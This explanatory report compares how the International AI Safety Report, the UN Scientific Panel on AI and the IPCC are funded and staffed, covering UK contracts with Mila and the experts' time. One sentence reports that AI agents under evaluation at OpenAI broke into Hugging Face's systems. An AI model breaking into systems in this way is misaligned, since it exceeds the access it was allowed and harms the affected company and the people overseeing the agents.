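# How the International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel on AI are funded, compared with the IPCC

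## The three scientific bodies and the ways they can be paid for

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) are international bodies of experts that review research on artificial intelligence for governments. The Report originated at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the United Nations General Assembly voted to create the UN Panel in 2025. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has done similar work on climate since 1988, and people who design scientific panels for other fields often use it as a model. All three leave policy to governments, but their founders, members and funders are quite different.

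### The International AI Safety Report

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the 29 countries present and the European Union agreed to support a review of the science of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at the time. The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the summit in India. The schedule is roughly yearly and follows the summits, with some shorter updates in between. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report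 announced one of these in November 2025, in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Until 2025 the series was called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

More than 30 people write the report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead writers under the Chair, then chapter leads and a writing group from universities, think tanks and research institutes. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) comments on the drafts. The 2026 nominating countries include New Zealand, which was absent from the 2023 Bletchley summit, but not the United States, which took part. Senior academic advisers, civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also read the drafts.

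The Chair, Bengio, has the final say. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he decided the scope, the choice of writers and the final wording. Advisory panel members who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The same rules gave the administration to a secretariat, the staff who organise the work but do not write the findings. The secretariat for the 2026 edition had fourteen named members. Nine were at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and five were at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal.

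### The UN Panel

In September 2024, the UN's member states decided to create a scientific panel on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly's resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, provides for 40 members who serve in their personal capacity for three years. They must give the Assembly one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they may add thematic briefs when they see a need. Military uses are outside their remit. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term.

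An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The 19 women and 21 men come from universities, companies, civil society and the technical community. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected as co-chairs Bengio, who also chairs the Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

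The UN Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN meeting at which the Panel's members present their findings. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the Panel's first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

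The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, which also includes staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. These staff do not direct the scientific work, and the UN has no right to review or approve the findings. However, the General Assembly controls the mandate and may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in a session that opens in 2027.

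### The IPCC

Two UN organisations, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. Its members are 195 governments, which elect a Bureau of climate experts to lead each cycle of work. Jim Skea of the UK has chaired the current Bureau since July 2023. The IPCC's authors are volunteers, numbering in the thousands according to Templeton and Wilkins (2026). They work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate, the impacts of warming and the ways to limit it. A separate task force is responsible for the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. Each of these four bodies has its own small office, called a technical support unit, and the IPCC has a permanent secretariat at WMO in Geneva.

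The IPCC's main product is the assessment report, a set of volumes that takes years to write. It has completed six so far, in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, five to nine years apart. Between assessments, it publishes special reports on single questions, such as the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and guidelines on emissions accounting. Governments have much more say over the text than they do at either of the AI bodies. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) describes three rounds of review, two of which involve governments, followed by a plenary session where delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

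Work on the seventh assessment has begun without an agreed timetable. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes the four timetables that governments were considering in October 2026. The earliest would have the first of three volumes ready in April 2028, and the slowest would have the last ready in July 2029. Governments met again online in early December and postponed the decision once more (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

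### What there is to pay for

None of these bodies does original research. The UK's founding statement limits the Report to summarising the best existing work. The General Assembly gave the UN Panel the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the IPCC does not run studies or monitor the climate. Their budgets therefore include no laboratories, satellites or field stations. They use papers and data that other people have already paid for, and most of the cost lies in getting experts to read this material, argue about it and write it up.

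Part of that cost is permanent staff to recruit the writers, convene the advisers, collect hundreds of comments on a draft and publish the report on time. Another part is the experts' time, whether the body pays for it, their employers do, or the experts volunteer it.

Meetings and travel can be expensive for a body with many members. About 300 people, including delegates from 89 member countries, attended the IPCC's four-day session in Lima in October 2025. The Report needs less of this, since under its first rules the advisory panel was to meet at least twice for each edition. Meeting online saves the fares, but someone still has to prepare documents and run the session.

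The text then needs editing. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues thank one person for checking and formatting the citations and another for copyediting. Translation is the last step, and bodies tend to limit it. The UN Panel published the executive summary of its *Preliminary Report* in the six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page offered the executive summary of the Report's first edition in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish.

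### Where the money can come from

How a body is funded affects how long it lasts, because a donor can stop giving at any time, while a member state with a legal obligation is supposed to keep paying. It also affects who can take part, because scientists and officials whose employers have no travel budget can't attend meetings unless someone else pays for their travel. Funding may also affect who has influence. *Financing the United Nations* (Baumann and Haug, 2024) argues that donors who choose what to fund gain a say over what UN organisations do, at the expense of the bodies where every member has a vote.

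**Assessed contributions** are membership dues. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Data Standards for UN System Wide reporting of financial data* (2023) defines them as fixed amounts, calculated by an agreed formula, that states undertake to pay when they sign a treaty. They finance the UN's regular budget, which is the Secretariat's core budget and is approved by the General Assembly. The formula is based on each country's share of the world economy, adjusted for low income per head and foreign debt. No state pays more than 22 per cent of the total or less than 0.001 per cent, and each owes its share whether or not it uses the services funded. Baumann and Haug note that arrears are common and that some states have temporarily lost their votes over them. The UN Panel is linked to this money through its secretariat, which the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support "within existing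 resources".

**Voluntary contributions** are gifts, so the donor decides how much to give, when, and whether to give again next year. In the simplest form, which UN accountants call core or untied, the organisation may spend the money on whatever it needs. Donors need not be governments. The General Assembly also appealed to companies, financial institutions and foundations for voluntary support for the UN Panel.

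**Earmarking** means attaching conditions to how a gift can be used. A donor to the UN can tie money to a project, a region or an issue, and can specify who carries out the work. If a government gives the UN money only for the UN Panel, the gift is earmarked from the UN's perspective because no other office can use it, but the Panel may still be free to spend it on travel, translation or staff. A stricter donor could fund only the travel of members from developing countries.

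**A trust fund** is an account in which an organisation keeps outside contributions for a stated purpose, separate from its other money. The organisation spends the contributions under its own financial rules. Several donors can pay into one trust fund, and their money is then pooled. The IPCC has a trust fund of this type, and all of its money comes from voluntary contributions by member governments, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* reports.

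**In-kind contributions** are goods or services, such as an official on loan, a meeting hall, a plane ticket or office space. They are harder to count than cash. The Chief Executives Board lets each organisation's accounting policies determine which of them to record as revenue, so the same loan of staff may appear in one organisation's accounts but not in another's. At the Lima session, the IPCC's secretariat acknowledged governments that had hosted technical support units, data centres, meetings and workshops in 2025, but ten countries, including France, India, China and the UK, replied that it had left out things they had provided.

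**Direct payment by one host government** bypasses the common account. The government employs the staff, signs the contracts and pays the invoices from its own budget. To the other participants, this looks much like in-kind support. But an in-kind contribution supplements a budget that the body itself holds, whereas here the host's spending is the budget, so anyone tracing the money has to look in that government's accounts. The Report is an example, since the UK has agreed with the other participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settle on a suitable long-term home for it.

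## How the UK government pays for the International AI Safety Report

The UK government pays for the Report by employing the civil servants at AISI who make up most of the secretariat, and by paying outside suppliers, chiefly Mila, for writing and production. UK law requires departments to publish notices about their larger contracts, so the price of the outside work is public, but the cost of the civil servants is not. DSIT does not appear to have published a total cost for the Report.

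### What AISI and Mila each do

The secretariat is a small part of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading AI systems before their release, informs policymakers about new capabilities and supports outside research with more than £15 million in grants. DSIT told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, in a letter that the secretariat provides "operational support" for the Report.

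That support is mostly staff time. Under the UK government's rules for the first edition, the secretariat was to handle the administration of recruiting writers, work with governments to form the Expert Advisory Panel, organise the panel's meetings, collect its comments and coordinate the resulting edits. Secretariat staff also had to meet the Chair regularly and advise him on making the text suitable for policymakers. The team has stayed much the same size. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update*, a shorter paper from November 2025, lists eight secretariat staff at AISI and five at Mila. By February 2026, AISI had nine.

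Mila has a different job, which is to staff the Report. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Resource* (2025), a notice dated 23 April, explains that AISI needed an outside organisation to find, hire, employ and pay the people who produce it. Most are technical specialists who write the text. The rest are production workers such as graphic designers, language reviewers, proofreaders and a copyeditor.

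Mila mostly recruits and pays people who work elsewhere. The 2026 edition lists 33 writers, including the lead writers and chapter leads, and only one gives Mila as an affiliation. The others work independently or at places such as Stanford, Oxford and the research group Epoch AI, and DSIT has not said which of them Mila pays. A government department would probably find it slow and awkward to put dozens of part-time writers in several countries on its own payroll for a few months, though DSIT does not give this as a reason for using Mila.

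It is less clear who pays the five secretariat staff at Mila. DSIT's notice places the secretariat at AISI and does not mention a branch at Mila. If the five staff manage the hiring and the payments, the contract may cover their salaries too. Alternatively, Mila may pay them from its own funds, which would mean it is subsidising the Report.

### Why DSIT did not invite other bids

Public bodies in the UK normally have to let suppliers compete for a contract of this size. The law allows exceptions, and DSIT has used one both times it hired Mila.

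The first time, the UK government stated in a notice of 16 August 2024 that only Mila could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", but did not specify the reasons. The notice lists price as the award criterion, but price can't have mattered much because Mila submitted the only tender.

DSIT gave a fuller account in April 2025, citing two legal grounds: only one supplier was technically able to do the work, and the new contract repeated or extended an earlier one. It based the first ground on Bengio's role as Chair. A minister had appointed him directly to lead the 2024/2025 edition, and the Secretary of State then agreed to extend his appointment by 12 months for the next one. DSIT considered it essential that the writers answer to him, and argued that only Mila, which it calls "Yoshua's organisation", could link them directly to him by holding their contracts.

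DSIT also cited Mila's expertise, calling the institute a global leader in AI safety research with the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI systems. It said Bengio had shaped the institute to complement his own research.

The case for Mila's expertise is reasonable, since an ordinary recruitment agency would struggle to tell a good specialist on AI evaluation from a mediocre one. But the size of Mila's research staff matters less than DSIT's wording suggests, because the Chair chooses the writers himself and almost all of them work elsewhere. The argument about accountability is also weaker than it looks, because a university or research charity could employ the writers on terms that require them to follow the Chair's instructions, and DSIT did not explain why that would fail. The best practical reason for the award is probably that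 Mila had already delivered two publications with the same Chair.

The arrangement has an obvious potential for conflict of interest, because Bengio, who leads the project, was scientific director of Mila, the institute that receives the money, when the first edition came out. DSIT stated in its notice that it had prepared or revised a conflicts assessment, but did not include the assessment.

The procedure gave other suppliers a short time to object. *International Resource* (2025), the award notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), dates the decision to 19 May 2025, almost four weeks after DSIT announced its intention. DSIT could sign the contract from 2 June, after a standstill period of eight working days.

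### The published contracts

Three contracts for the Report are public. Two are with Mila, and the third is with Acolad UK, a commercial agency, for translation. DSIT awarded the translation contract in 2025 under a framework agreement, which means it chose Acolad from a list of suppliers it had already approved, either directly or after a small competition.

| Supplier | Work | Value | Dates | Edition |
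|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mila | A final report and an interim publication | £200,000, excluding VAT | Concluded 16 August 2024; no start or end date published | First (January 2025), with the interim version of May 2024 |
| Mila | Finding, employing and paying writers and production staff | £720,000 | 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026 (estimated) | Second (February 2026) |
| Acolad UK | Translation | £62,820 | 18 September 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Second (February 2026) |

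According to the UK government notice, the £200,000 contract covers both the final report and an interim publication, but DSIT signed it in August 2024, three months after the interim version had appeared. DSIT later confirmed that Mila had also worked on the interim version. Mila may therefore have started without a signed contract and been paid afterwards, or an earlier agreement may have covered the first months. No earlier contract for the Report appears to be public.

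This makes it hard to compare the costs of the two editions. The second contract with Mila is worth 3.6 times as much as the first, though each covers roughly a year's work. DSIT may have bought more the second time, since the 2025 notice mentions designers and proofreaders and the 2024 notice does not describe the services. The £200,000 may also not have been the full price of the first edition. Translation costs are hard to compare too. Somebody must have translated the first edition's executive summary, but there seems to be no separate contract for that work.

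The £720,000 contract is easier to match to specific publications. Its title refers to the 2025/2026 edition, and it runs from four months after the first edition was published to the month after the second. The UK government also published two shorter papers in that period, *First Key Update: Capabilities and Risk Implications* in October 2025 and the *Second Key Update* in November. Lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl worked on both the October paper and the 2026 edition. The contract therefore probably paid for some of the work on the updates, although DSIT does not list them among the contract's purposes.

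Planning for the 2026 edition began before the contract did. Bengio and colleagues credit two advisers to the Chair, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, with a planning phase from February to July 2025, after which both became consultants to the team. The contract could not start until June, so any payment for the first four months of planning came from another source.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) originally expected the contract to start on 15 May 2025. The later start shortened the contract by about three weeks, but the price did not change. In July 2025, DSIT's procurement record, *International Resource* (2025), contained only the April and May notices, with no amendment. There is no sign of a further award for work after 31 March 2026.

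The three contracts total £982,820 across both editions. DSIT awarded the contracts at these values, and the final payments may differ. For example, the translation contract has a published range of £0 to £62,820, so £62,820 may be a ceiling.

### What the 2026 edition cost

The two known contracts for the 2026 edition, £720,000 for Mila and £62,820 for translation, total £782,820. Mila's price is the same with and without VAT. The translation notice does not specify whether VAT is included, so the total could change by about £12,600 at the standard 20 per cent rate.

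The largest missing item is probably the pay of the nine AISI staff in the secretariat. The estimate below is based on an assumed average salary of £50,000, plus £20,000 for the employer's pension and national insurance contributions, a total of £70,000 each per year. These are round numbers rather than published rates. The work is assumed to have taken twelve months, from the start of planning in February 2025 to publication in February 2026. Nobody outside the government knows how much of their time these staff spent on the Report, so the table shows three possibilities.

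| Share of working time spent on the Report | Estimated cost of nine AISI staff | Estimate plus the two contracts |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | £157,500 | £940,320 |
| Half | £315,000 | £1,097,820 |
| All of it | £630,000 | £1,412,820 |

On these assumptions, the edition cost the UK between £0.9 million and £1.4 million. The assumed share of staff time affects the total most, because it changes the staff cost by a factor of four. Pay has a smaller effect. At £90,000 each, nine full-time staff would cost £810,000, and the total would rise to almost £1.6 million. The staff cost may be slightly too high, since one of the nine does not appear in the November 2025 list and may have joined late.

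In other respects it is too low, because it leaves out office space, computers, travel, the website and launch events. It also leaves out work that other organisations funded themselves or with money from third parties. For instance, Bengio and colleagues drew on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for their scenarios of how AI might develop by 2030, and neither organisation is a party to the published contracts. Experts also advised on and reviewed the report, and much of their time cost the UK nothing.

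Parliamentary answers and published replies to information requests do not seem to include an official total for UK spending on the report. Public descriptions of the UK's role tend to mention its support without discussing funding. In February 2026, for example, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report acknowledged the UK's operational support but did not give a sum.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) can produce such totals on request. On 12 September 2024, a member of the public asked what the Bletchley summit had cost, and DSIT replied 18 days later that it had spent £27.7 million in the 2023/24 financial year (*Response: Cost of the AI Safety Summit*, 2024). The two contracts for the 2026 edition of the Report amount to less than 3 per cent of that. A similar request about the Report might well succeed, but if AISI doesn't record its secretariat's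 time separately, DSIT would have no figure to release.

### What the government controls

A government that pays for a scientific report could try to influence its conclusions. The UK has given up the most direct way to do this, because the Chair has the final say, but it still has several other ways.

The government's most important decision is whom to appoint as Chair. Ministers have appointed Bengio for one edition at a time, so they could have chosen someone else in 2025 without breaking any promise to him. The government also decides how much to spend. A smaller contract with Mila would have meant fewer writers or less of their time, whatever the Chair wanted.

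The UK government could also influence the report through the secretariat. Under the government's rules, secretariat staff advise the Chair on whom to recruit and help him seek agreement when members of the Expert Advisory Panel disagree. All the panel's comments go through them. The Chair can ignore their advice, but the rules don't require them to publish it, so outsiders can't check how often he takes it. The rules also make openness about the process subject to government confidentiality and security classification. They include a call for transparency about contributors' interests, but nothing about budgets or accounts.

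Those rules applied only to the first edition and its interim version, and the government was supposed to review them before any later edition. The division of power seems to have survived. In its 2025 notice, DSIT again made the Chair responsible for settling the scope and selecting the writers and senior advisers. It also expected him to promote the Report to policymakers and the media, including at summits. The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that the writers, under the Chair's leadership, jointly had "full discretion" over the content.

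The UK government went further about the first edition, saying that neither industry nor governments had influenced the content. These assurances are not independent evidence, because they come from the government that paid for the work and the people it paid. The way the work is organised does support them to some extent. The Chair's institute, not a ministry, contracts the writers, and an official who disliked a paragraph would have to persuade Bengio to change it. The Expert Advisory Panel could also object if the text began to resemble British policy.

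The first edition of the report was Crown copyright, and the 2026 edition is also "Crown owned". However, the government has released the 2026 edition under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and republish it as long as they acknowledge the source. This limits the power that ownership gives the UK, because a future host could build on that edition without buying the rights.

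The report gives the UK visibility. Kanishka Narayan, then a minister at DSIT, signed one of the forewords to the 2026 edition, which mentioned AISI and the summits, and enquiries about the edition go to a DSIT email address. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government was about to host the next summit, signed another foreword. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of "the governments that have supported its development". Support from governments other than the UK may mean nominating experts and commenting on drafts, since none of them has published a cash contribution.

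### The search for a permanent home

The UK never presented its role as permanent. Under the UK government's rules of February 2024, the secretariat was to look for ways of continuing after that year and try to announce a plan before the full first edition came out. The announcement came on the day of publication, 29 January 2025. In the press release *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Bengio would stay as Chair for 2025.

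The promise covers the secretariat and sets no end date, but it does not commit the UK to a yearly edition or to paying for writers, who account for much of the known cost. The government did not say who has to agree on the new home or what would make one suitable. It said only that discussions in several forums would inform the choice, including the UN's Global Digital Compact and the network of AI safety institutes, a group of government bodies similar to AISI.

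The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), an American think tank, proposed in August 2024 that a separate international body, led by independent scientists and with a permanent host institution, should assess the risks of advanced AI every year. It accepted that the UN could host this work, but the UN was also the likely host for a broader assessment of AI. Carnegie warned that running both under one organisation could make the narrower report slower, less focused and less independent. It saw at least three plausible hosts, all imperfect, and called the network of safety institutes a logical successor to the UK.

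Both forums the UK named have since moved in other directions. The Global Digital Compact led to the UN Panel, which publishes its own reports. Bengio and colleagues responded by narrowing the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the Panel's work. They dropped subjects the first edition had included, such as bias, privacy and copyright. The narrower scope makes the two bodies easier to tell apart and weakens the case for merging them.

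The network of safety institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes how its members changed the name at a meeting in San Diego and committed themselves to the science of testing AI systems. Reviewing the whole literature on AI risk fits that purpose less well. The UK also became the network's coordinator, so moving the Report to the network might change little in practice unless other members agreed to share the work and the costs.

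Nothing public since February 2026 shows that the participating countries have chosen a host, or that anyone has committed money to a third edition. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Prime Minister decided in July 2026 to divide the responsibilities of DSIT, which signed the contracts, among other departments, and AISI is to move to the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet does not mention the Report. If AISI keeps the secretariat, the Cabinet Office will presumably take on the staff costs and any new contract with Mila.

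Narayan is still responsible for AI, as a minister at both the Cabinet Office and the new business department, according to the address on a September letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In October he and the Cabinet Office announced a renewed agreement on AI security with Canada, where Mila is based. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for sharing information on the risks of frontier AI and for possible staff exchanges between the two countries' institutes. It contains no plan for the Report, though an agreement about testing and security would not necessarily include one.

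The next summit is an obvious occasion for a third edition. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its dates as 21 and 22 June 2027. DSIT published its first notice about the Mila contract for the 2026 edition a little over nine months before that edition came out. On the same schedule, a notice for a Geneva edition would have been due around September 2026, and none seems to have appeared. The government could still be preparing one, since in 2024 it concluded its contract with Mila three months after the interim version came out.

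## The experts' time, paid and unpaid

Much of what the three bodies use is the working time of experts whose salaries come from elsewhere, so it never appears in a budget. The Report is the only one of the three known to pay the experts who write it. The UN Panel's members and the IPCC's authors receive no fee, so their universities, companies and governments pay for their time, or they do the work in the evenings and at weekends.

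### Payment for work on the Report

The writers are the only group of experts with a known source of pay, which is Mila's contract with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Individual fees are not public, and some of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition may not have been paid. If Mila had split the contract's full £720,000 equally among them, each would have received about £21,800 for up to ten months' work. The actual average must be lower because the contract also covers designers and proofreaders, though a lead writer may have earned much more. These sums suit part-time work alongside another job, which most of the writers have. Two writers, Stephen Clare and Girish Sastry, give their affiliation as independent.

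It is not known whether Bengio receives a fee as Chair. When DSIT announced the Mila contract, it listed his duties but did not mention a salary or how many days he would work. He is also a professor at the Université de Montréal and co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation, and those posts may support his work as Chair. His two advisers later served as consultants, which suggests they had a paid contract, but no terms are public.

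The 24 senior advisers are mostly professors, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, they give the writers direction, advice and support. The rules promise contributors published names and shared credit, but do not mention paying anyone. Some advisers may still receive a fee, since DSIT described the Mila contract as covering the people "required to deliver the report", which could include them.

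Most members of the Expert Advisory Panel work for a government or a public agency. The UK's July 2025 list of members for the *International AI Safety Report* included Canada's chief science adviser, a deputy director at Kenya's communications ministry and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Commenting on drafts is presumably part of these officials' jobs, so their governments pay for their time. Other nominees worked elsewhere, including at the University of São Paulo and Sony.

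The outside reviewers are the largest group. Bengio and colleagues thank 18 companies, about 30 civil society organisations and 71 individuals for reviewing drafts informally. Staff at Anthropic or Microsoft probably did this on company time, but there is no public information on whether any reviewers received fees. The 2026 edition credits "over 100 experts", and nobody has published how many of them were paid.

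### The UN Panel's experts on mission

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described a seat on the Panel as a "non-remunerated position". The UN General Assembly's resolution required candidates to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, but it does not specify a number of hours.

On appointment, the members became "experts on mission", a legal status for people who carry out tasks for the UN without joining its staff. Under a 1946 convention, this status gives them the privileges and immunities they need for the work. In return, they promise in writing not to take instructions from any government or other outside source.

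Expert-on-mission status does not determine whether an expert is paid. According to the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), some experts on mission sign a consultant contract, which normally includes a fee. Others, such as members of the International Law Commission, have no contract because a UN body has given them a task. The Panel's members are in much the same position as the Commission's.

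The regulations forbid experts on mission to accept payment from a government or private source for their UN work. They may keep their jobs, and the official commentary assumes most will, since they usually serve part-time. The commentary does not discuss a professor who drafts a chapter during working hours, or a company that lets an employee attend Panel meetings on full pay. Presumably both are allowed, because otherwise few people with full-time jobs could serve.

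The regulations refer to a travel and subsistence allowance that the UN may pay, and that it reduces when an event's host covers the trip. The General Assembly also encouraged donors to offer travel support to participants from developing countries. Members therefore probably do not buy their own tickets, but the UN does not appear to have published how much it paid for the Panel's travel, or to whom.

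That leaves the members' employers to pay for their working time. Most are universities, judging by the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank each employ one member, and a few others work at public research bodies such as Australia's CSIRO.

### How many hours the UN Panel's members gave

The UN has published just enough for a rough estimate of the experts' time. The Panel held a three-day plenary in person and over 60 virtual meetings in about three months, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The length of the meetings and the attendance are not public, so the estimate has to assume both.

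Suppose that all 40 members attended everything, that each of the plenary's three days lasted eight hours and that each of the 60 virtual meetings lasted 90 minutes. The plenary then took 40 × 3 × 8 = 960 hours of members' time, and the virtual meetings took 40 × 60 × 1.5 = 3,600 hours. The total is 4,560 hours, or 114 hours per member. One person working 1,700 hours a year would need more than two and a half years to match that. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the members' time would be worth $456,000.

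This could be too high, because full attendance is unlikely. The Panel can form working groups, and a working group's meeting would normally involve only its own members. Time zones are another obstacle, since members work in places as far apart as Colorado and Australia. The total falls quickly if fewer people joined the virtual meetings:

| Members at each virtual meeting | Plenary (all 40 members) | Virtual meetings | Total |
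|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 960 hours | 3,600 hours | 4,560 hours |
| 20 | 960 hours | 1,800 hours | 2,760 hours |
| 10 | 960 hours | 900 hours | 1,860 hours |

Even the top row is probably lower than the total hours worked, because it leaves out the work members did between meetings. Their report lists 386 references, and somebody had to find and read those sources, draft the text and deal with comments. If each member spent one eight-hour day a week on this for 13 weeks, it would add 4,160 hours.

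Members had help with the drafting. Three people from the United Nations University provided editing and drafting support, and nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, such as its human rights office. The drafting staff answered to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. Their help would have saved members some time, but the UN has not said how much of the text they drafted.

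### The IPCC's volunteers

IPCC authors sign up for longer, about three years, according to *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning* (2025) from the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. They attend four week-long meetings in person and regular online meetings, and work full-time for periods when a draft is due. At 40 hours a week, the four long meetings take 160 hours per author. Assuming full attendance, UN Panel members spent 114 hours in meetings in their first three months, a much faster pace.

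The work can also continue after the three years. The IPCC chose authors for the first volume of its sixth assessment in January 2018, and governments approved the report in August 2021. Many authors were still checking the text during production, which ended in July 2022.

The IPCC doesn't pay its authors, though it covers travel for those from developing countries. The InterAcademy Partnership advises people considering the role of coordinating lead author, who runs a chapter, to apply if they have the ability and "institutional support". In practice, that means an employer who keeps paying their salary while accepting less teaching or research. *Science for implementation* (North, Hunter and colleagues, 2022) classified the fifth assessment's 818 authors by employer. Academic institutions employed 426 and research organisations 302, while the other 90 worked for governments, consultancies,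 development banks and similar organisations. Governments fund many of these employers, so taxpayers in the authors' home countries probably pay a good part of the cost.

Author teams also rely on chapter scientists, usually early-career researchers, for technical and logistical help. For the seventh assessment, the IPCC and its supporters have been looking for ways to fund chapter scientists from the global south (roughly, developing countries), who are likely to need the money more than tenured professors.

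### Who can afford to serve

North and colleagues surveyed 29 fifth-assessment authors who worked outside research, and 23 of them thought the work demanded too much time. The sample is small, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. But 27 of the 29 described their experience as positive overall, so the complaints about time did not simply reflect general dissatisfaction.

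The workload of IPCC authors has been growing. *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) reported that publications on climate change increased by more than 500 per cent between the fourth and sixth assessments, and review comments by more than 260 per cent. Author teams grew much less over that period, and shrank between the fifth and sixth assessments. Some authors stopped contributing partway through, which left more work for their colleagues. Connors and colleagues could only guess why, since people who had dropped out were unlikely to answer the survey. The pandemic was probably one reason, and lack of pay may be another, because an unpaid author loses no income by leaving.

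The biodiversity panel IPBES does similar work. *Stakeholder participation in IPBES* identifies lack of time as the main barrier for its experts, followed by lack of payment for their time and lack of support from their employers. A fee would help most if it freed an expert from other duties, such as teaching, because a small payment on top of a full workload wouldn't give them more time.

Experts from poorer countries seem to face more of these problems. Seventeen of the authors North and colleagues surveyed disagreed that authors from all countries had equal influence over the final text. In interviews, some put this down to meetings in a language that was not the authors' own, and others to a belief that colleagues from the global south had less time for IPCC work. Access to research can also be a problem. Ninan Karachepone, an author from a developing country, said in an IPCC newsletter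 that paywalls kept him from reading many journal articles, although the IPCC and colleagues in richer countries helped him get copies.

Moving meetings online saves on fares but does not solve the problem. Connors and colleagues found that about 66 per cent of authors from developing countries saw benefits in virtual working, compared with 89 per cent of those from developed countries. One chapter leader in the South West Pacific blamed late-night calls for a decline in their health. These answers date from the pandemic, so they may exaggerate the drawbacks of meeting online in normal times.

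Uncertain deadlines make it harder still to fit unpaid work around a job. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*, one IPCC scientist warned that researchers would struggle to accept a nomination without knowing when they would have to do the work. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, a lead author, said in Inside Climate News's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* that the uncertainty could exclude researchers, especially those in the global south.

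Unpaid work has not stopped the IPCC from recruiting more widely. Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record high representation from global south* reports that 42 per cent of the new authors are based at institutions in the global south, the highest share so far. Authors are split evenly between north and south by citizenship, so a fair number of southern citizens work at northern institutions, which presumably pay their salaries.

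The IPCC's chapter teams also recruit contributing authors to help with particular topics. Nobody selects these authors for regional balance, so it is harder to achieve. In the volume that Connors and colleagues studied, Africans made up 9 per cent of the appointed authors and review editors but only 2 per cent of the contributing authors. Europeans made up 39 per cent of the first group and 53 per cent of the second. Unpaid work is at most part of the explanation, because teams may have asked people they knew, and Europe has more climate scientists.

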